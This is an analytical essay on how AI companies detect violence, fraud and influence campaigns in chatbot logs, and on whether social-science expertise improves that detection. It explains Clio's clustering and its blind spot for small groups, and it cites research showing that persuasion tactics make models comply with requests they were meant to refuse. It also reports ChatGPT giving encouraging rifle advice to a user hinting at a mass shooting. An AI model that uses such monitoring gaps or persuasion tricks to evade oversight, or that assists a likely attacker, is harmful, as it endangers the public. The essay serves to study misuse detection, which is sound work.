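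### Finding the same activity in many accounts

Frauds and influence campaigns often use several accounts, so each account's history may look unremarkable. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns across millions of conversations without having staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a language model first describes each conversation, for instance by summarising the user's task. A second program turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the descriptions into groups, each centred on the average of its embeddings. A language model gives every group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can explore as a map.

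Clio's main advantage over a classifier is that analysts don't have to specify in advance what to look for. The researchers imagine an analyst who explores the "Writing" area of the map, notices a large group titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (text meant to rank highly in search engines), and marks it for review. A single request of this kind is ordinary marketing, but in a real case Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were trying to produce search-engine spam, and banned them.

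Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats whose subjects the researchers already knew, it identified the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test measures how well Clio groups conversations by subject, and an analyst still has to recognise which groups are suspicious.

Clio would not find the man with the grudge because, to protect privacy, it discards any group that comes from only a few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. A lone attacker's questions would either fall into a discarded group or be mixed into a large one about, say, workplace disputes. Anthropic could lower the limit, but analysts would then see more about identifiable people who had done nothing wrong.

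When a pattern or an account looks suspicious, investigators take over. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists their sources of leads as detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available material. Some leads therefore come from outside the company, and monitoring chat logs could not reveal them. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who is behind it. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the classifiers.

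### A Russian campaign in Latin America

In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned a group of accounts run from Russia and aimed at countries across Latin America. It called the campaign "Dark Clark". Much of the activity was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

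The operators mostly asked ChatGPT for office work: translating and editing material and, above all, writing reports to their superiors. Some of the reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The operators also asked about Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. Either request could be innocent on its own, since a real research institute might want help with a salary report and a student might ask about Politology.

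NPR reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that fakes were a minority of the work. They included supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, a man presented as an employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. Read on its own, a script like that could pass for a scene in a radio play.

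The reports to superiors showed that the requests had a common purpose. They described a body called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its supposed head, "Mia Clark", did not exist, and the operators used her name to hire local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. A program that searched those articles for machine-written propaganda would have found little. The discussions of wages and hiring helped convince OpenAI that the operators ran the center rather than just working for it or watching it.

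OpenAI then compared the reports with public events. In one report, the operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and in response a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. On this evidence, OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, the highest rating it had given.

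The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the investigators could not simply believe the reports. Two of their claims involved events that earlier reporting had connected to Politology. These were a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti attacking him in Buenos Aires. The operators might have been Politology staff or, since they were known to exaggerate, might have been taking credit for its work. OpenAI did not decide which. An outside investigation had also found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark.

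*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (CyberScoop, NPR and Antoniuk, 2026) does not report what led OpenAI to the first account or how it grouped the others with it. A program or a tip could have done either. To make the later links, someone had to recognise that the dog-collar story had a history, find the school event in the Peruvian and Polish press, and understand why Bandera's name would cause trouble in Poland. That takes knowledge of Russian influence work and of the countries concerned, which a person might get from journalism, intelligence work or a degree in political science. A language model with web access could probably also do some of the searching.

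Dark Clark is a weaker example of premise 2 than it first appears, because the operators described their plan to ChatGPT in their own reports. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". A good classifier might have flagged a single report about impersonating education officials. A man planning an attack has no superior to impress, so he may never write such a report.

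An Iranian campaign in the same OpenAI report is closer to the problem in premise 2. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and draft emails pitching them to editors, as any freelance journalist might. But they used seven invented names and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Software could easily detect that a few connected accounts were pitching articles under seven names. To find the published articles and establish that the journalists were fake, someone had to search outside the chat logs.

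### Where the record runs out

Parts of a plan may leave no trace in one company's records because people carry them out offline or with another company's tools. In 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News", and a year later it caught the operation using ChatGPT again. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube and TikTok, and OpenAI could not confirm which tools. Sharing information between companies might solve this problem, but a better monitor at OpenAI would not have.

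Within one company's records, engineers have largely answered the complaint that software does not connect messages. Monitors can follow a conversation, summaries can connect one user's separate chats, and clustering can connect thousands of accounts. Premise 2 still holds for tools that read one message at a time, but it is no longer a good reason to think a company needs a criminologist to notice that five messages belong together.

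Deciding how much the five messages mean is harder. A monitor needs something like the percentages in the table above, which it normally learns from examples that people have labelled. Real attack plans are rare, so developers have few examples, and OpenAI tested its update on conversations written to resemble dangerous ones. Whoever writes or labels such examples builds their own beliefs about dangerous people into the system. If those beliefs are wrong, the software will link the messages correctly but still misjudge the man who sent them.

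## What each discipline looks for

According to Premise 3, social scientists can correct such beliefs because they already know what preparation for violence, fraud or propaganda looks like. The disciplines proposed for monitoring teams study quite different things, so the premise may be true for one kind of misuse and false for another. A concept helps a reviewer only if it describes something that can appear in a chat log and that harmful users do more often than harmless ones.

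### Making a threat and posing one

The most developed research concerns violence and comes from forensic psychology, which applies psychology to crime and the law. Threat assessment grew out of the US Secret Service's work on people who attack public figures. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) sets out its principles for police officers, who knew how to investigate a crime after it happened but had little guidance about a person who might commit one. Reviewers at an AI company similarly have little guidance about users who might commit a crime.

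Fein and his co-authors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by saying he will hurt someone, often just to vent. He poses a threat if he is moving toward an attack. Many people who make threats are not dangerous, and some attackers never threaten anybody. A reviewer who doesn't know this will worry most about the user who types that he'll kill his boss, and may overlook a user with a grudge who hasn't threatened anyone.

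*The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) cites two studies that together cover 58 people who attacked or assassinated public figures. None of them had directly threatened the target or warned the police. But a direct threat predicts violence better when the two people are close, which is known as the "intimacy effect." A threat against a senator may well be venting, but the same words are much more worrying when they are about a former girlfriend. A reviewer who had learned only that threats are a poor guide could dismiss a serious threat against the girlfriend.

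Threat assessors also treat violence as a process that can take months and leave traces. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Warning Behaviors* (2016) lists six steps on the pathway: grievance, ideation (beginning to see violence as an answer to the grievance), research and planning, preparation, breach (getting past whatever protects the target) and attack. The man's five weeks of complaints show a grievance. His questions about knife law and the car park might be research, and buying a knife might be preparation.

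Most people with a grievance never move toward violence, so Fein and colleagues tell investigators to ask whether someone is moving toward an attack or away from one, and what might change that direction. A new job could lead the man away from violence, and losing a lawsuit against the company could push him toward it. His calm question about the car park may be better evidence that he is moving toward an attack than his angriest message, which a reader without the idea of a pathway would probably pick out as the most dangerous.

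### What 63 active shooters did beforehand

The best-known figures on this process come from the FBI. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, examined police files on 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. They could establish the planning time for 34 of them, and 26 of those had planned for a week or longer, which is encouraging for monitoring that follows a user over time. But the study left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, so its sample was bound to contain planners.

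Fifty of the 63 had an identifiable grievance, most often about something that another person or an employer had done to them. Ideology or hatred of a group was the main grievance in only four cases. These are some of the other findings:

| What the shooters did before the attack | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed violent intent to a third party | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| The same, among those under 18 | 7 of 8 | 88% |
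| Threatened or confronted the target (if they had a specific one) | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Thought about or attempted suicide | 30 of 63 | 48% |
| Studied earlier attacks | 13 of 63 | 21% |
| Researched the site | 6 of 63 | 10% |
| Worried someone by what they said aloud | 60 of 63 | 95% |
| Worried someone by what they wrote | 17 of 63 | 27% |
| Worried someone by what they did online | 10 of 63 | 16% |

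Forty-six of the 63 already had some connection with the site, often as a worker or a student, which is why so few researched it. Someone who worked in an office for years probably knows when its car park empties, so a monitor that waited for that question, as in the example of the man with the grudge, could miss the more typical attacker, who doesn't need to ask.

An untrained reader could easily overlook the figure for suicide. If a company sent messages about self-harm to one group of reviewers and messages about violence to another, both groups might miss the combination. In the FBI study, at least 21 of the 63 shooters (33%) had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide in the year before the shooting. A national survey found that 4% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 8, though the two sources define suicidal thoughts differently.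 But 4% of American adults is nearly ten million people, and almost none of them will shoot anyone.

For most other behaviours, the researchers made no comparison with people who never attacked anyone, and they warn readers not to use the findings as a checklist. The study therefore provides only the numerator of each likelihood ratio. It reports that 56% of shooters revealed their intent. If one harmless person in 1,000 says similar things, the ratio is 560 and such talk is alarming. If one in ten does, the ratio is 5.6, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could do very little with that signal.

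### Whether talking to a chatbot counts as leakage

Threat assessors call this kind of revelation leakage. Meloy and O'Toole define it as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. The third party is usually a friend or relative, but the definition also covers diaries, videos and means of communication "yet to be invented", which presumably include chat logs. In one of their cases, Sirhan Sirhan wrote in his diary for months that Robert Kennedy must die, then killed him in 1968.

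Unlike a diary, a friend can notice that someone has changed. According to Silver and colleagues, schoolmates, partners, teachers and relatives most often noticed something wrong. Only six of the 63 shooters had worried someone they knew online. It isn't clear that people tell a chatbot the same things they would tell a brother, or for the same reasons. Some might boast to friends but ask a chatbot only practical questions, while others might confide in it because nobody they know will find out.

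Even an expert who hears a clear case of leakage may not recognise it. Five months before Charles Whitman shot and killed 14 people from a tower at the University of Texas in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up there with a rifle and shooting people. The psychiatrist did not report it, and said afterwards that other students often made similar references to violence. His explanation matters for the likelihood ratio, which depends partly on how often harmless people make such remarks. Meloy and O'Toole admit that the studies of leakage they reviewed had no comparison groups and used different definitions, so he couldn't have learned from this research how much weight to give the remark.

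### Eight warning behaviours

Leakage is one of eight "warning behaviours" that the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed in 2012 as signs of rapidly rising risk. Their list supports structured professional judgement, in which an expert works through a fixed set of researched factors instead of relying on instinct. In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) supply the comparison that the FBI study lacks. They surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who said they had made an explicit threat of violence, of whom 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt violence and 124 said they had not. The table gives percentages and likelihood ratios calculated from the study's counts.

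| Behaviour | Meaning | Violent | Not violent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with soldiers, police or earlier attackers | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the plan, that tests the person's ability | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
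| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do violence | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target directly | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight behaviours were clearly more common among the violent group. Direct threats hardly distinguished the groups, partly because everyone in the study had threatened somebody. Most of the behaviours tend to occur together, so a reviewer can't multiply the eight ratios, which would give nearly 8,000. When the researchers analysed the behaviours jointly, only pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression improved the prediction. Each raised the odds of violence by a factor of roughly three or four after allowing for the other two.

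These are the most useful numbers for a monitoring team, but they come from an anonymous paid survey. Respondents who became violent may remember a build-up that wasn't obvious at the time. "Violence" included pushing and spitting, so the study covers much more than planned attacks. About half of the group was violent, compared with a tiny share of chatbot users. The people who weren't violent still reported an average of two warning behaviours. If a ratio of 4.4 applied to the man with the grudge, one clear case of leakage would raise his odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000.

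TRAP-18 is a tool for assessing possible terrorists that combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a history of violence. In *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, Allely and Wicks (2022) say that accurately predicting an individual attack is probably impossible because attacks are so rare, but that practitioners can still prevent attacks if they focus on behaviour and manage the risk. A school or police team can manage a hundred worrying people by talking to them, involving their families or finding them treatment. An AI company can mostly only warn, ban or report a user, and doing so mistakenly does more harm than an unnecessary conversation with a counsellor.

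### From case files to chat logs

Threat assessors normally use much more than a chat log. Fein and colleagues recommend interviewing the person, his relatives and his co-workers, as well as consulting police, court and medical records. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, points out that assessment relies on signs other people can observe, and that somebody may become radicalised in private conversations with an AI system without showing any of them until very late. The company can see those conversations but not the rest of his life, while an outside assessor can look into his life but can't see the conversations.

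Varga wants companies to watch for increasing fixation, a narrowing grievance, rehearsal and practical research across a user's conversations. This sensibly translates threat assessment into signs that software could look for. However, Varga developed a commercial system that monitors people's conversations with AI. He also accepts that the current evidence is mainly case studies written after attacks. These cannot show how many harmless users follow the same course.

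A few attackers' chat logs contain the patterns that threat assessors would expect. According to Mother Jones (2026), the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. A later Mother Jones article (2026) adds that he had described himself as lonely and said that women hated him. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, including some about earlier mass killings. Research and planning are easy to recognise in both records, but everyone who has read them already knew about the attacks.

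Threat assessors who spoke to Mother Jones think chatbots may also change the process. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, describes "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and can put together a plan in minutes that they couldn't have made alone. If she is right, a monitoring team may have much less time than the weeks of planning recorded in the FBI's files. Another practitioner described half a dozen recent cases in which technical answers had given insecure people a feeling of power. The cases are confidential, so outsiders can't check them, but they suggest that a reviewer should read the chatbot's replies as carefully as the user's questions.

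The best evidence from online writing comes from extremist forums. ScienceBlog's *Social Media Analysis Reveals Early Warning Signs of Far-Right Terrorist Activity* describes a University of Bath study that used more than 200,000 posts to compare convicted terrorists with non-violent extremists. The main warning sign was talk of logistics, planning and violent action, which in some cases appeared up to four years before the crime. Plenty of people with hateful views never act on them, but a reader without this background might still concentrate on the most hateful posts. Forum posts are public and addressed to other extremists, though, so the same people might have written quite differently to a chatbot.

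Researchers can also give this knowledge to software. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) had two trained people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, apply TRAP-18 to the same case file. GPT-4o's own description of TRAP-18 had contained errors, so the researchers first gave it a guide of about 2,400 words. Its ratings then matched both people's on all eight warning behaviours, and it took less than two minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours for the people. Agreement on the ten longer-term characteristics was much weaker, but the two people also disagreed with each other about some of those.

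The study used one case file with only three of the eight warning behaviours present, and Meloy, one of the researchers, earns income from TRAP-18. Agreement also doesn't show that anyone was right about the danger. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that a psychologist must read every flagged conversation to recognise the warning behaviours. A company might need one to write the guide and handle cases it doesn't fit.

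### Fraud as a series of jobs

Criminology's most useful idea for monitoring fraud is the crime script, which Derek Cornish introduced in 1994. A script breaks a type of crime into the steps an offender has to complete, from preparation to getting away with the proceeds. For each step, the analyst identifies who does the work, what they need and where somebody could stop them. A script includes little about the offender's personality, which suits a monitoring team that may never learn who the offender is.

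Take a fraud in which a stranger befriends someone online and persuades them to put their savings into a fake investment. A simple script would have these steps:

1. Invent a person, with photographs and a life story.
2. Contact many possible victims and keep the ones who reply.
3. Talk to them every day for weeks without mentioning money.
4. Bring up an investment and let the victim make a small profit.
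5. Encourage larger payments, then invent taxes or fees when the victim tries to withdraw.
6. Move the money through other people's accounts and disappear.

A chatbot could help with most of these steps, and the requests would often look innocent, since plenty of people want help with a dating profile or an affectionate message in a foreign language. Gang members may also divide the work, so one account might contain only translations. Someone who knows the script can check whether several accounts are part of the same scam and work out which missing steps to look for. They may also know that fraudsters sometimes return to their victims posing as lawyers who offer to recover the lost money for a fee. In February 2026, OpenAI banned users who had posed as a dating agency and others who had posed as law firms. Someone who knew about recovery fraud would at least check whether the two groups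 were connected.

Fraud of this kind is much older than chatbots. Security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author Barath Raghavan describe the "big store" cons of the Depression, in which teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses to draw in victims, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026). They say successful scams are often slow because the swindler needs time to change how the victim understands the situation. A monitoring team therefore can't treat weeks of friendly messages with no request for money as proof of innocence.

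Researchers usually build crime scripts from court files and from interviews with offenders and victims. Like the FBI study, these sources describe guilty people and give little information about how often honest people do the same things. Scripts also go out of date when criminals change their methods. Someone who spent ten years investigating fraud at a bank might know the current scripts better than an academic criminologist, so a team's need for this knowledge only partly supports hiring someone with a social science degree.

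### Influence campaigns and local knowledge

Political scientists who study propaganda ask who benefits from a message, who its audience is, and how it reached them. One useful concept is information laundering, in which the source of a claim passes it through apparently independent outlets until readers can no longer tell where it began. In 1983 an Indian newspaper, the *Patriot*, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the United States had created the AIDS virus. Soviet intelligence had planted the letter, and Soviet media later cited the newspaper as a source.

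The Iranian operators who placed almost 100 articles under invented names used a similar method. A reviewer who thinks of propaganda as crude slogans would see a freelance journalist polishing an article, while one who knows about laundering would ask where the article would appear and who would quote it. The fake research center in Latin America also resembles the con artists' fake businesses, because most of the visible activity in both was real enough to convince the people involved.

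Regional knowledge is more specific than training in a discipline. The investigators of that campaign had to understand what Stepan Bandera's name means in Poland, and general training in political science might not have helped them. Expertise on Russia would help little against a campaign in Myanmar. No company can employ an expert on every country, so companies might do better to have a few investigators who know whom to ask.

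The evidence that such knowledge helps comes mostly from successful investigations. In these cases investigators actually used chat logs, and most threat assessment research has no such examples. But companies publish the campaigns they catch, and nobody knows how many they miss or how often they suspect sincere activists. Someone who believes a government's propaganda may repeat it for free, and his messages could look just like those of someone the government pays.

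### Codes, dialects and jokes

Linguists distinguish what a sentence literally means from what a speaker does with it. Pragmatics, the study of the latter, covers irony, hints and coded references. Anthropologists learn how a particular group talks by spending time with it. Both disciplines are relevant to violence and hate speech, where a phrase can mean something quite different to members of a group than to everyone else.

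Meloy and O'Toole describe the case of Matti Saari, a Finnish student who in 2008 stopped people in the street and asked them, "Humanity is overrated, isn't it?" He was quoting a slogan from a T-shirt worn by the man who had carried out a school shooting in Finland the year before, but to most people the question would sound like a gloomy joke. Saari had also told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking. Five days after the remarks in the street, he killed ten people at his school.

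The slogan is the kind of clue that a specialist in violent online groups would recognise and a general reviewer wouldn't. Saari's remark to his half-sister is much harder to interpret, because knowing how irony works isn't enough to tell whether a particular person is being ironic, especially when he may not be sure himself. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical, political and personal talk of violence from talk that may be dangerous, but a joke like Saari's could fit more than one of these categories.

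Knowledge of dialect mainly helps to prevent false alarms, and the evidence for this is better. Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found that classifiers trained on popular datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Much of the problem came from the people who had labelled the training data. Annotators who were told which dialect a tweet was in were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This is a rare case in which social science knowledge measurably changed people's judgements of text, and the remedy was a short instruction that didn't require a linguist to read the tweets.

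Research on identity fusion, in which a person's identity merges with a group's, is more relevant to dangerous users. It suggests that fused people are more willing to fight and die for the group, particularly if they think it is under threat and see its enemies as less than human. A reviewer might therefore pay attention when someone starts calling strangers in a movement his brothers. But soldiers, football fans and church members also talk this way, so the wording is weak evidence without other signs.

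Language models compete strongly with experts in this area, because a large model is trained on more dialects and slang than any linguist could study. Models are weaker on a code that a small group invented last week. Someone who follows the group every day might spot the new code and add it to the software's instructions, which would help until the group changed it again.

### Persuasion of people and of models

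Social psychologists study how people influence each other. Robert Cialdini identified six principles of persuasion: people tend to return favours, stay consistent with earlier commitments, copy others, obey authority, agree with people they like, and want what is scarce. A fraudster may use all six. Someone who knows them can see why a fraudster would ask a victim for a tiny favour long before asking for money, since a victim who has agreed once is more likely to agree again.

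But honest salespeople and charities use the same principles. A user who asks a chatbot for an appeal that mentions a deadline and a famous supporter is probably raising money for a legitimate cause, such as a hospital. The principles explain why a fraudulent message works, but do little to distinguish it from ordinary advertising.

In 2025 Meincke, Cialdini and colleagues found that classic principles of persuasion could also make a language model more likely to comply with requests it was meant to refuse. Someone who had studied only computer security might not expect this, because ordinary software doesn't respond to social pressure. The finding is about how a model behaves, so it doesn't show that social psychologists are better at spotting manipulation in a log.

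In their January 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan compare a language model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant. The worker has instincts about people, a lifetime of learning whom to trust, and training in the restaurant's procedures. He tends to stop when something feels wrong, and can ask his manager. Schneier and Raghavan argue that models treat all this context as text, are too confident and too eager to please, and make a decision when they should ask for help. As a result, they say, models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a child.

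The essay argues from examples, but one of them points the other way. A man who phoned fast-food restaurants and claimed to be a police officer persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. A commenter on the essay argued that since nobody can teach people to be immune to con artists, models trained on human writing will probably fall for them too. Schneier and Raghavan blame the models' overconfidence and eagerness to please on training choices, and their failure to pause on poor engineering. Social psychology may therefore help describe these weaknesses, but engineers would have to fix them. Some manipulation also relies on technical disguises that no con artist would try on a person, and knowing about persuasion doesn't help with those.

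### When the missing expert is a chemist

The argument for social scientists looks weakest for weapons and malware. A criminologist could read a long series of questions about laboratory work without noticing that they cover the difficult parts of making something dangerous. A biologist or chemist might notice at once, and would also know when an alarming question is standard coursework. Similarly, a security specialist can judge whether a program would work as an attack. Without this technical knowledge, a reviewer can't tell how much help the model gave, whatever he thinks of the user's motives.

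Intent also matters less for the worst of these harms, because a company can withhold the most dangerous details from everyone. It needs someone who knows which details those are, and AI companies already hire weapons specialists for this work.

Social science still has a role, though a smaller one. Political scientists who study terrorism can say which groups have wanted such weapons and why most failed, which helps a company decide what to worry about. Reviewers also have to decide which users to report, which depends on the users' intent.

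Judging some requests takes both kinds of knowledge. A reporter at Mother Jones asked ChatGPT how to keep a common rifle working reliably, and later mentioned shooting at many things in a short time. ChatGPT gave detailed and encouraging advice. The reporter knew that gun failures had made some mass shootings less deadly, and making that connection takes some knowledge of both guns and past attacks. But target shooters ask about reliability too, so neither kind of knowledge would show why someone was asking.

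The table matches each type of misuse with the background that seems most useful. The ratings show how strong the evidence is that this knowledge helps people identify misuse. That evidence can be weak even where the underlying research is good.

| Type of misuse | Most useful background | Strength of evidence | Where the concepts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence | Forensic psychology and threat assessment | Moderate for offline behaviour, weak for chatbots | **Offline behaviour; not tested on chat logs** |
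| Violent extremism | Threat assessment, with linguistics and anthropology | Moderate for public forums, weak for chatbots | **Offline behaviour and forum posts; not tested on chat logs** |
| Fraud | Criminology or fraud investigation, with social psychology | Weak: mostly descriptions of known frauds | **Mostly offline behaviour; not tested on chat logs** |
| Influence campaigns | Political science and regional expertise | Moderate: successful investigations, but no error rates | Propaganda cases; investigators have used them on chat logs, without a controlled test |
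| Hate speech and coded threats | Linguistics and anthropology | Good for reducing false alarms about dialect, weak for finding dangerous users | Speech and social media; **not tested on chat logs** |
| Manipulation of a model | Machine learning and computer security, with social psychology | Moderate that persuasion affects models, weak that psychologists detect it better | **Human behaviour offline**; later experiments on a language model |
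| Chemical and biological weapons | Chemistry and biology | Strong in principle, since judging the answer requires the science | Technical knowledge, which applies directly to the text |
| Malware | Computer security | Strong in principle, for the same reason | Technical knowledge, which applies directly to the code |

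## Whether trained experts judge intent better

According to premise 4, people trained in social science judge signs of violence, fraud or propaganda better than other reviewers do. "Better" could mean that they are more accurate. It could also mean that they agree with each other more, so the outcome for a user depends less on who reviews the case, or that they know better what else to find out before deciding. One of these advantages doesn't guarantee the others. For example, two reviewers who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other but both be wrong.

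Most of the evidence comes from lie detection, psychiatry and criminal justice, where researchers have been testing experts since long before chatbots existed.

### Detecting lies

When a user says he is writing a thriller, reviewers have to judge whether he is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from true statements. The judges didn't know the speakers, decided on the spot, and had no equipment or special training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, since people tend to believe what others tell them.

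In 19 of the studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements. "Expert" meant anyone whose job involves being lied to, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. Non-experts did better by an average of 0.025 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a large advantage for either group. In Bond and DePaulo's comparison across all the studies, experts seemed slightly more inclined to think people were lying. A reviewer who is more suspicious but no more perceptive would catch a few more liars but also wrongly accuse more novelists who are telling the truth.

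A judgement that someone is lying is also weak evidence that they are. The judges called 47% of lies and 39% of true statements lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Two findings are more encouraging for people who read chat logs. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, and better than those who watched a silent video, so a reviewer may not lose much by never seeing the user's face. Judges with some prior exposure to the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those without it, which is a small reason to let reviewers read a user's earlier messages.

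These experiments leave out most of what an investigator does. A reviewer can spend an hour on a case and check some of what the user says, such as by looking for earlier chapters of the thriller in his account. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) also points out that lie detection studies nearly always make half the statements lies. The share of chatbot users who are lying about a violent plan is far smaller. Bond and DePaulo's results are good evidence against hiring a psychologist to sense dishonesty in the way someone writes, but they provide little evidence about how well a psychologist can judge intent by looking for facts.

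### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinicians predict behaviour better than a formula that uses the same kind of information. A formula might add a point for each earlier offence and subtract one for a steady job, while a clinician considers everything and forms an impression. Meehl had only about 20 studies, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later covered 136 studies on a wide range of predictions, and the formula still almost always did as well or better.

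Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most studies the experts were not substantially worse, but they seldom did better and cost far more than a formula. Formulas probably do better partly because they are consistent, whereas a clinician may treat the same fact as serious one day and trivial another.

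The research on formulas doesn't show that software will beat psychologists at finding dangerous users. Researchers can only build and check a formula if they have plenty of cases with known outcomes, such as patients who relapsed or prisoners who reoffended. An AI company has very few confirmed attackers among its users and usually never learns what happened to the people it banned. A formula built without known outcomes would apply somebody's opinion consistently, which is worth something, but that opinion could still be wrong.

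### Predicting violence with a checklist

Clinicians who predict violence by impression alone have a poor record. According to In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, a 1981 report found that clinicians were right in only about one case in three when they predicted that mentally ill offenders would be violent after release. But *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008) reported that experts no longer believed that psychiatrists and psychologists cannot predict which patients will be violent.

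Structured professional judgement, which gives assessors a fixed list of factors but leaves them the final decision, had become common in the meantime. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies that directly compared structured tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 assessments. The tools were significantly better at predicting violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

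Their review was needed because the earlier evidence was poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had examined nine previous reviews and found that none directly compared tools with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Some used court decisions as a stand-in for clinical judgement.

The 2025 result concerns the tools' total scores, but in structured professional judgement the assessor isn't supposed to just add up the score. The result therefore supports the list of factors more than the expert's freedom to depart from it. Palo Alto University summarises research in which tools that use a formula and tools that leave the final decision to a professional did not differ significantly in accuracy.

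Discretion sometimes helps. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* describes a study that compared guided judgements with two formula-based tools. The judgements were made by research assistants working from files, though, so the guidelines may explain the result more than clinical experience does. Clinicians in ordinary practice can also do fairly well with guidelines. In *Predictive validity of SVR-20, RSVP, HCR-20, PCL-R* (2025), a field study of people convicted of sexual offences, clinicians' summary ratings scored between 0.67 and 0.80 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that, between a person who reoffended and one who didn't, the clinicians would have rated the reoffender higher 67% to 80% of the time.

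Such results look much weaker when applied to the general public. Palo Alto University reports that 41% of the people rated high risk by violence risk tools went on to commit a violent offence, and that 91% of low-risk ratings were correct. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* describes a review of 24,827 people in 13 countries, 24% of whom offended again over an average of 50 months. If roughly the same share of people in the violence studies offended, those who offended were only about 2.2 times as likely to have been rated high risk as those who didn't, and calling everybody low risk would have been right 76% of the time. Perhaps one in 100,000 chatbot users is planning an attack. At that rate, an equally accurate high-risk rating would still flag about 45,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

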